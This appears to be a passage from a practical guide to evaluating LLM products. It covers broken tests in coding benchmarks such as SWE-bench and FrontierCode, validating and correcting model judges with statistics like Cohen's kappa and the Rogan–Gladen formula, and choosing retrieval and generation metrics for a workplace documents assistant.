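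One of the too-strict tests belongs to a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint comes with a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a project. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which programmers write to state what kind of value a variable holds. The user wants the diagram to show `a : String` for the hint `a: str`.

The developer who originally fixed this put part of the solution into a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests begin by importing that function by name:

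```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention the name. If a model solves the problem with a function called `read_type_hint`, or without a new function, the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams. The test was reasonable for the original developer, who knew the name, but became unfair when it was used to grade other people's solutions.

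A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that cover more than its description. The original change fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and its tests cover all three. The task describes only one, a missing root at zero. OpenAI saw models fix that issue correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training, and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro too, after the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. About 30% of the tasks are broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and the company retracted its recommendation.

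In the second audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one, coding agents with access to the project's code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. A separate audit of the whole benchmark, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. It is unsurprising that this is lower than OpenAI's figures for broken tasks, since a task with weak tests is broken but easy to solve.

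The two reviews differed most on tests with low coverage, which check too little of the requested feature and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with agents.

### Tests that accept wrong code

A test that is too weak is harder to notice than one that is too strict, because a bad solution passes and leaves no failure to investigate. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) measured this problem on HumanEval, an early benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. In one task, the function must return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order. The solution passed all of HumanEval's tests for that task but failed when both lists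 were [6, 8, 1].

The researchers built EvalPlus to add tests. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each task, and a program varied them, for instance by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. EvalPlus then compared each solution's output with that of a reference solution. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the expanded set. The reference solutions were wrong in 18 of the 164 tasks. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected 31 December 1999.

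These models are long out of date, but the study has a useful result about which tests to keep. Liu and colleagues looked for small sets of tests that would work as well as the full set:

| Tests per task | How the researchers chose the added tests | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Original tests only | 88.4% |
| 11.3 | To run every branch of the code that the full set runs | 86.0% |
| 13.8 | To catch wrong solutions that other models had written | 78.7% |
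| 764 | All of them | 76.2% |

A handful of tests chosen for the mistakes they catch did nearly as well as hundreds of tests. Tests chosen for code coverage added little, because a test can run a faulty line without checking what the line did. This gives product teams a reason to build tests from bad outputs they have seen.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. A language model first wrote tests for relevant lines that the existing tests didn't run. It then wrote wrong patches that passed, and new tests to reject them. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. All 11,041 came from the 30 best agents on the benchmark's public ranking at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

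One task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to the PostgreSQL database. The password has to be text, so the correct patch converts whatever it receives to text. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed, though they would fail if the password were a number.

Earlier estimates were much lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong, and an older method of adding tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Some of the difference could come from Yu and colleagues' tests being too strict. They inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found overly strict tests in 53, which they corrected before computing the 19.8%. Leaving out those 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. Their figure is probably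 higher mainly because they searched harder, by writing wrong solutions on purpose.

The same explanation may apply to SWE-Bench Pro. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, the stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. A harder benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily have better tests. The drop is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's review, in which reviewers named low coverage as the main problem for 4.1% or 9.4% of tasks. The measures differ, and OpenAI reviewed only flagged tasks, but people and agents who read a test seem to overlook gaps that a deliberately wrong solution would expose.

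### What the tests never checked

Even a test suite that separates working code from broken code leaves out much of what people want. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether developers would accept patches that pass the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, the people who decide which changes enter those projects, reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes) written by five AI models. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

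The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, acceptance rates were 24.2 points below the automatic test scores with this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. The adjusted figure is fairer because it doesn't count the maintainers' ordinary disagreements against the models. But it relies on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

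Some rejected patches didn't solve the issue or broke other code, and better tests could have caught these failures. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent submitted one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after a maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

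The maintainers also read 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only 1 of the 27 issues involved. This result can be reconciled with OpenAI's audit because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, and counted tests that would reject many valid solutions, whether or not a particular model had written one.

One response is to build the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published the first version of its FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. Maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects, spent more than 40 hours on each, and decided which faults would block a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some checks use ordinary tests. Others limit which files a patch may touch, or run the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they must fail. A language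 model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so that they don't reject a valid solution over a function's name, as in the Pylint task. A model judge assesses the quality of the style.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) is stricter still, with 43% more blocking criteria per task. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug and the same bug exists in a similar place, the agent should fix both. Cognition also checked the reference solutions more closely, and in 80% of the tasks the reference now differs from the change the project originally accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1.

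Testing for unstated requirements brings back the risk of tests that are too wide. Cognition argues that an agent can infer these requirements from the instructions and the existing code, and OpenAI uses the same standard to decide which requirements are fair to test. Opinions will still differ on individual cases. In one task from the first version, the agent had to print all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The user would see identical output, but the patch failed a blocking criterion because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed the function. A maintainer has good reason to insist on that criterion. Cognition reports far fewer wrong verdicts than on SWE-Bench Pro, but it keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check this.

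A product team faces the same choice when, for example, an employee asks how much notice parental leave requires and the assistant gives the twelve weeks but doesn't mention the application form. If the team wants every such answer to mention the form, it should say so in the prompt before it writes a test for it.

### Auditing a team's own tests

A team can test its tests by running them on outputs whose quality it already knows. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for model-written test suites, does this with a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones for each issue. A good suite accepts the correct patches and rejects the incorrect ones. The documents team can collect similar pools of good and bad replies from its traces without paying to generate new ones.

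Suppose it saves 20 acceptable replies to questions about absent colleagues and 20 that reveal something private. In this invented audit, the sick-leave test rejects 13 of the acceptable replies, because polite refusals tend to mention sick leave, and accepts 6 of the bad ones. Adding more forbidden words would catch more leaks and reject even more refusals. It is better to check the trace:

```
assert not any(p.folder == "personnel records" for p in trace.passages)
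```

If no personnel record reaches the model, the reply can't quote one, however the model phrases it. The new test would still miss a reply that repeats something private from an ordinary document, such as a team calendar. The team should keep the 40 replies and add a reply like that.

Real traces may contain few bad outputs for a given test, so the team has to write some. Lu, Pan and colleagues have each FrontierCode task's author write a deliberately lazy or incomplete solution and try to get it past the checks. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the checks reject it. For the notice test, the lazy reply might be "12 weeks" with no mention of what has to happen by then, and the valid alternative might be "84 days". A language model can suggest more examples of both kinds. After tightening a test, the team should run it on the good replies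 again, since Yu and colleagues' stronger tests were at first too strict in about a tenth of the tasks.

The team should start with tests that fail in every regular run. These tests may be unfair, so someone should read a few of the outputs they rejected. This won't reveal weak tests, which pass bad outputs, so the team should also read a random sample of outputs that passed. If a competent new employee with the same prompt and documents could not have known what a failed test required, the team should change the prompt or the test.

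Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every public ranking should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. A product team can keep a smaller audit trail for its own test suite. Suppose the team has 200 tests and has audited 150 of them. If a new prompt scores four points higher on all 200 but no higher on the audited 150, the whole gain comes from the 50 unaudited tests, and the team should audit those before concluding that the prompt is better.

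## Grading free text: reference answers, model judges and people

In the invented error analysis, 11 answers applied the rules for a different group of employees, which was the most common failure that code can't catch. Such an answer can match a current company document word for word, so a person or a model has to check it against the employee's situation.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

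The oldest automatic scores for text count the words it shares with a reference answer. BLEU, from machine translation, combines the shares of an output's words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from research on summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference turns up in the output. Suppose the reference is "Employees must give twelve weeks' notice before parental leave starts." Two replies would get these scores:

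| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE (single words, F1) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Employees must give two weeks' notice before parental leave starts." | No | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| "Tell your manager at least twelve weeks ahead." | Yes | 0.22 | 0 |

The wrong reply shares nine of its ten words with the reference. The correct reply shares two of its eight words, and its BLEU score is zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

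BERTScore instead compares embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. This gives paraphrases more credit. But "two" and "twelve" appear in similar contexts, so swapping one for the other barely lowers the score.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human labels on 200 answers to factual questions. Most answers that ROUGE marked as wrong were wrong, but it missed many wrong answers that a model judge caught. The sample deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed, so the gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller.

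Another cheap method uses a small model to estimate whether the reference answer implies the generated one. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) tested this in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, using 3,600 answers from each of three question sets. The implication scores correlated strongly with a GPT-4o judge's verdicts, while two similarity scores correlated mainly with each other. Implication therefore looks like the better substitute, although the scores were compared with a model's verdicts and not with people's.

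Similarity scores are still useful for other jobs. hamel.dev recommends them for improving search and for measuring how varied a set of outputs is. They can also help a team decide what to read after a prompt change, since the replies that differ most from their earlier versions are a sensible place to start.

### Building a model judge

A model judge needs a narrow question. According to hamel.dev, the most common mistake is to make one judge look for too many kinds of error, and each type of failure should have its own judge. A prompt for the 11 answers with the wrong group's rules might look like this:

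```
Employee group: {group}
Question: {question}
Passages: {passages}
Answer: {answer}

Does the answer apply another group's rule to this employee?
FAIL if it presents a figure, deadline or entitlement as this
employee's when it applies only to another group.
PASS otherwise, even if the answer is incomplete or badly written.

Example: a warehouse worker asks about breaks, and the answer
gives only the office rule. FAIL
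Example: the answer gives both rules and states which one
applies to warehouse staff. PASS

Give your reason in one sentence, then PASS or FAIL.
```

The judge can't answer this question without the employee's group, which may not appear anywhere in the conversation. Irrelevant text can make a judge worse, so adding the whole trace is not the solution. hamel.dev suggests removing one piece of context at a time and checking whether the verdicts still match human labels. It also recommends starting with a strong model and trying cheaper ones once the prompt works.

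A classifier, which chooses from a fixed set of labels instead of writing text, can also serve as the judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that classifiers were cheaper and faster than LLMs but made mistakes in the same places.

A judge is worth building only if the failure survives a simple fix, such as adding the employee's group to the assistant's own prompt.

### Pass or fail, ratings and comparisons

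Many teams have judges rate answers from 1 to 5, but hamel.dev advises against this because graders disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose middle values to avoid deciding. A team that wants to track partial progress can split the question up and, for instance, count how many of five required facts an answer contains.

The evidence for pass/fail is weaker than this advice suggests. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that judges matched people with an F1 score of 0.72 to 0.76 on pass/fail verdicts, and 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was a third option. But with equally common labels, random guesses would also score lower with three options (about 0.33) than with two (about 0.50), a gap almost as large as the one in the study.

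*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which human graders were more consistent on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. In the paper's own experiment, 12 graduate students and six models rated 150 items on three scales. The models agreed most with the students on a scale of 0 to 5 and least on 0 to 10. The experiment didn't include pass/fail grading, but it shows that teams shouldn't compare scores from different scales, especially for open-ended writing, where the same model's ratings changed noticeably with the scale.

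The better argument for pass/fail grading is that a team has to decide whether an answer is acceptable. If the average score rises from 3.2 to 3.7, the team still can't tell how many more answers are acceptable.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two outputs and picks the better one. This works for choosing between two prompts that both produce acceptable answers, but the winner may still be too poor to release. Style also sways pairwise verdicts more easily than separate ratings. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers that a judge had rejected, making them more confident, wordier or more flattering without improving their content. The judges, four open models from 2024, then changed their preference in about 35% of pairs. When they rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, the outcome changed in only 9%.

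When two answers followed their instructions equally well, judges that rated them separately gave identical ratings in at least 84.6% of cases, while judges that compared them as a pair declared a tie in at most 7.3%. Identical ratings were correct in these cases, but a judge that gives most answers the same rating may also miss a small real improvement.

### Agreement with experts

A high rate of agreement with an expert can be meaningless. In the invented sample, 289 of 300 answers don't have the wrong-group failure. A judge that passed everything would agree with the expert on 96% of the answers and catch nothing. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about judges that accept most answers. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

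κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each assigned passes and fails at random, at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and the judge that passes everything gets 0.

On narrow criteria, some judges now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, and *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional questions, both found this. On Brazilian university entrance exams, *BLUEX v2* (2026) found that the judge still fell short:

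| Benchmark | κ, judge and person | κ, two people |
|---|---|---|
| *SLR-Eval* | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| *PRBench* | 0.54–0.61 | 0.59 |
| *BLUEX v2* | 0.64–0.69 | 0.82 |

Agreement tends to be lower on broad questions. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best judge chose the same overall winner as the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time, with a κ of 0.44. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern supports asking narrow questions.

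Reported percentages also depend on whether ties are counted. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models from spring 2026, on human comparisons of chatbot answers. The judges matched people 79% to 85% of the time, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it. Even if graders agreed by chance a third of the time, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, because the percentages exclude comparisons that people called a tie and κ appears to include them. Counting ties also lowers agreement between people, which *MindTailor* (2026) cites as 81% on the same benchmark without ties and 63% with them.

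When a model judge and an expert disagree, the judge's errors may be mostly in one direction. The judge in *BLUEX v2* was too lenient, while those in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* were stricter than the experts. A team therefore can't assume which way its own judge errs.

### Biases in the judge

In pairwise comparisons, the order of the outputs can decide the winner. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four model judges compare the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the summaries changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs. They usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, whether it came first or second. Allowing the answer "Equal" and having the judge reflect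 on each criterion reduced these inconsistencies by 44% to 65%.

Running the judge again in the same order won't expose this bias. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was almost perfectly repeatable, yet its preference for one position moved the win rate 19 points away from an even split, compared with 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The summaries that Zarei and colleagues studied were close to paraphrases of each other. Answers from two versions of one assistant often are too, so a team should run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

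The evidence on whether length affects judges' verdicts is mixed. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, but 57% after the researchers held all summaries to the same length budget. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges.

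Word count may be the wrong way to measure a model judge's bias towards longer answers. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two answers with the same content but penalised obvious filler. The strongest of the study's 15 judges were close to neutral. A team can test for this bias by including long bad answers and short good ones among its labelled examples.

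Judges may also favour text from their own model or related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found such preferences, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of text and images tended to give their own outputs higher scores. Self-preference is hard to separate from quality, because a model's own answers may be better. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. According to hamel.dev, it is usually fine to use the same model for the product and for a narrow pass/fail judge, as long as the verdicts match human labels.

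### Measuring a judge's errors

To validate a judge, an expert labels answers as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdicts. hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 labelled answers for each type of failure. A team with 200 could draw the prompt's examples from 20, use 90 to improve the judge, and keep the last 90 for a single final test. The test uses separate answers because repeatedly adjusting the prompt to fit the same 90 may produce a judge that works only on those.

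Both groups of 90 should contain at least 30 bad answers. The wrong-group failure occurred in 11 of 300 traces, so the expert would have to read about 1,600 random traces to find the 60 needed. Searching for likely failures is faster, but it tends to find the obvious ones, which can make the judge look better than it is.

The final test gives two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad answers that it fails. hamel.dev counts a failure as the positive case, which swaps the two names. With these rates, the earlier formula for flawed unit tests becomes

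observed pass rate = g × TPR + (1 − g)(1 − TNR).

where g is again the true share of good answers. Solving for g gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60, and 70% of the answers to a set of hard questions are good. The judge passes 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 78.5% of them. The correction recovers the true rate, since (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 70%. If a new prompt raises the true rate to 75%, the judge passes 81.25%, so a 5-point gain is measured as 2.75 points. With this judge, the measured rate is too high when fewer than 89% of the answers are good. Above 89%, the judge wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly passes, so the measured rate is too low.

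### What uncertainty does to the correction

The team knows TPR and TNR only from a sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)².

Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labeled bad and good answers. Suppose the team measured TPR and TNR on 50 answers of each kind and then ran the judge on 1,000 new ones. The corrected 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. Running the judge on a million answers would reduce this only to about 11, because the uncertainty from the human labels remains.

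An expert who labelled 100 random answers would get a margin of 9 points, so using the judge here makes the estimate less precise than using no judge. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of direct human labels. If TPR and TNR are equal, the condition implies that both must exceed about 85%, or about 93% if 90% of the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

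A judge can still save work by grading every new version of the product, while the expert would have to start again each time. But the judge's TPR and TNR may change with the version. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The better model was ahead by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading the better model's answers, for which TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the other model.

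Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++. For each version, it starts with the human pass rate on a labelled sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and the labelled answers. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. In the biology case, PPI++ correctly identified the better version but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure.

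PPI++ needs a labelled sample with the same share of good answers as the rest of the data. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* recommends an even split of passes and failures for calibration, which is fine for measuring TPR and TNR but would bias the PPI++ estimate. Before trusting a comparison between two prompts, the team should label some answers from both and check whether the judge's error rates are similar. If the wrong-group judge fails 60% of bad answers from the old prompt but only 30% from the new one, the new prompt's higher pass rate may be entirely due to the judge missing more bad answers.

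### When people disagree or change their minds

Human labels are also uncertain. In *SLR-Eval*, two reviewers disagreed on 89 of 852 decisions. On the 763 where they agreed, the majority of nine model verdicts matched them 95.8% of the time, so many of the apparent judge errors were on decisions where the reviewers also disagreed.

For most small and medium-sized companies, hamel.dev recommends letting one expert decide what counts as good. If several people label answers, they should do so independently, then discuss the disagreements, write a rule or example for each and relabel the affected cases. A single expert makes the labels more consistent but not necessarily right. Having a second personnel specialist label a few dozen answers is also useful, because frequent disagreement between the two probably means the company needs to clarify a policy.

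Criteria drift, the change in an expert's standards during error analysis, affects these labels too. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) after observing nine practitioners grade the output of a prompt that extracted names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen used their grades to select automatic checks.

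Some participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. One gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking it was bad. Participants also meant different things by the same criterion. For a rule against hashtags, one wanted "#Nike" left out entirely, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which matched what only one of them meant.

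The study followed only nine people in sessions of about an hour, so it can't show how common drift is or when it stops, but it does give teams good reason to expect it. When a definition changes, the expert should review the earlier labels. Otherwise TPR and TNR will partly measure the difference between the expert's old and new standards.

### Ready-made metrics

Evaluation tools come with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. hamel.dev advises against using these scores to measure quality, because a product can score well on them and still fail its users. It does accept using them to find traces worth reading.

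A ready-made metric is worth using as a measure if it targets a failure the product has and passes the same validation as a custom judge. Suppose a helpfulness score passes 46 of 50 good answers and 41 of 50 answers that apply another group's rules. Its TPR is 0.92 but its TNR is only 0.18, so it is nearly useless for detecting this failure, even if the wrong answers really are polite and detailed. But a standard language detector may catch almost every reply in the wrong language, in which case the team would gain nothing by building its own. Ready-made scores for RAG, such as faithfulness, need the same check against human labels.

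## Choosing between retrieval metrics and generation metrics

When the documents assistant answers wrongly, either the retriever missed the right passage or the model misused it. A new prompt rarely helps if the passage was missed, and a better search engine rarely helps if the model already had it. Retrieval metrics score the passages before the model writes anything and are cheaper to run. Generation metrics score the written answer, which is the only part employees see.

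### Scoring the passages

The common retrieval metrics start from labels that state which passages are relevant to each test question:

recall@k = relevant passages among the first k / all relevant passages

precision@k = relevant passages among the first k / k

reciprocal rank = 1 / rank of the first relevant passage

nDCG@k = DCG@k / DCG@k of the best possible order

The last one, normalised discounted cumulative gain, builds on this sum over the ranks i from 1 to k:

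DCG@k = Σ (2^rᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1).

Here rᵢ is the label of the passage at rank i, usually 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. Because of the logarithm, a passage counts for less the further down the list it appears.

Suppose exactly one passage answers the parental-leave question, and the model reads the first five results:

| Rank of the relevant passage | Recall@5 | Precision@5 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG@5 |
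|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Not in the first five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only relevant passage ranks third of five retrieved, the DCG is 1 / log₂ 4 = 0.5. Ranking it first would give the best possible DCG, 1 / log₂ 2 = 1, so nDCG is 0.5. Moving the passage to first place doubles nDCG and triples the reciprocal rank, but a model that reads all five passages may answer equally well either way.

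Reciprocal rank and nDCG come from search engines for people, who read from the top and may stop at the first good result. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* that these metrics suit RAG poorly because a model takes in all the passages together. Position can still matter. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, did worst when the one relevant passage was in the middle of a list of irrelevant ones. But on more varied sets of passages, adding a learned weight for each position to a metric hardly improved how well it predicted the answers.

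Recall@k is therefore a sensible first choice, with k set to the number of passages the model reads. It can also show that evidence is missing when reciprocal rank does not. For example, a question might need both the parental-leave policy and the rules for shift workers. If the retriever ranks them first and seventh, reciprocal rank is a perfect 1, but recall@5 is only 0.5.

Recall@k can't reach 1 if more than k passages are relevant, as can happen with broad questions. In 2025, TREC, NIST's long-running series of search evaluations, tested RAG systems on questions such as how sport affects society, from athletes' pay to changes in equipment. In the results that Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, no system had a recall@100 above 0.24, presumably because many more than 100 passages were relevant.

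The same results show why k matters. One elaborate pipeline scored 0.67 on nDCG@30 and 0.17 on recall@100, while a plain search model scored 0.60 and 0.21. The pipeline looks better for a generator that reads 30 passages, but the plain model does as a first step if another model will pick the best passages from its top 100.

### Scoring the answer

Answer correctness is agreement with the facts, which a team checks against a reference answer or an expert's judgement. Faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support the answer:

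faithfulness = claims that the passages support / all claims in the answer.

RAGAS, an open-source evaluation tool, has a model judge split the reply into claims and check each one. Answer relevance is how well a reply addresses the question. To estimate it, RAGAS has a model write three questions that the reply would answer, then measures how similar their embeddings are to the original question's. Some questions have no answer in the documents, and the correct-refusal rate is the share of these for which the assistant says it found nothing. The team also has to count refusals of answerable questions, because an assistant that refused every question would have a perfect correct-refusal rate.

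These metrics can disagree about a single reply. Suppose last year's handbook required eight weeks' notice instead of twelve:

| Passage the model received | Reply | Correct? | Faithful? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current handbook | "Twelve weeks." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last year's handbook | "Eight weeks." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Last year's handbook | "Twelve weeks." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Current handbook | "The handbook covers parental leave." | No | Yes | No |

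The second reply has perfect faithfulness and relevance, but the employee still misses the deadline. Every answer that accurately quotes an outdated document would pass a faithfulness check.

When an assistant cites its sources, the team can check each citation. TREC's assessors gave a sentence 1 point if the cited passage fully supported it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Dividing the total points by the number of citations gives a kind of precision, and by the number of sentences a kind of recall. In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one with no citation. Its precision is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The team needs both figures because a system can raise its precision by citing sources only for the sentences they most clearly support. To save time, the assessors checked only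 the first citation in each sentence, so a sentence that combined two sources could lose points unfairly.

Faithfulness also depends on how the prompt asks for the answer. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had a model answer 50 questions from the same passages under three prompts. Faithfulness was 0.82 when the prompt asked for one short sentence, 0.86 when it didn't mention length, and 0.64 when it asked for detail. Longer answers contain more claims that the passages may not support. The detailed answers scored highest after a statistical adjustment for length, but the prompt determined most of the length, so the adjustment can't reliably separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of length.

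In another of their comparisons, a prompt that asked for a supporting passage for each claim scored 0.16 to 0.18 higher on faithfulness than one that asked for a single concise sentence. This held for all three RAG pipelines they tested. Under the same prompt, the pipelines differed by at most 0.06. A team that uses faithfulness to compare retrievers should therefore keep the answer prompt fixed.

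### Finding which part failed

To locate the assistant's failures, the team can run 200 questions that the documents answer. For each, it records whether the evidence was among the passages the model received and whether the answer was correct. This requires saved traces, since the final answers alone don't show what the retriever found. An invented result:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
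| Evidence found | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Evidence missing | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The assistant answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, or 75%. It receives the evidence for 160 of them and answers 140 of those correctly, or 87.5%. Perfect retrieval would therefore raise overall accuracy to about 87.5%, if the other 40 questions are no harder than these. If the retriever stayed the same but the model used all the evidence it received, 170 answers would be correct, or 85%. The two improvements have similar potential, even though 30 of the 50 wrong answers lacked evidence.

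Real improvements will be smaller. Let s be the share of questions for which the retriever finds the evidence, a the accuracy with evidence, and b the accuracy without it. Then

total accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b = 0.80 × 0.875 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 75%.

Finding the evidence for another 10% of questions would raise overall accuracy by 0.10 × (0.875 − 0.25), or 6.25 percentage points. Raising accuracy by 10 points on the questions where the evidence is found would add 0.80 × 0.10, or 8 points. The team can compare these gains with the work each would take.

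The 40 questions without evidence may well be harder, since a vague question can confuse both the retriever and the model. The team can check by manually adding the right passage to each prompt. If the model then answers 28 of the 40 correctly, perfect retrieval would give an accuracy of (140 + 28) / 200 = 84%, slightly lower than if the model made perfect use of the evidence already found.

TREC separated retrieval from generation in a similar way. Participants could submit ranked passages, answers written from a ranked list that the organisers supplied, or answers from their own complete system. When everyone writes from the same list, differences between the answers come from the generation step.

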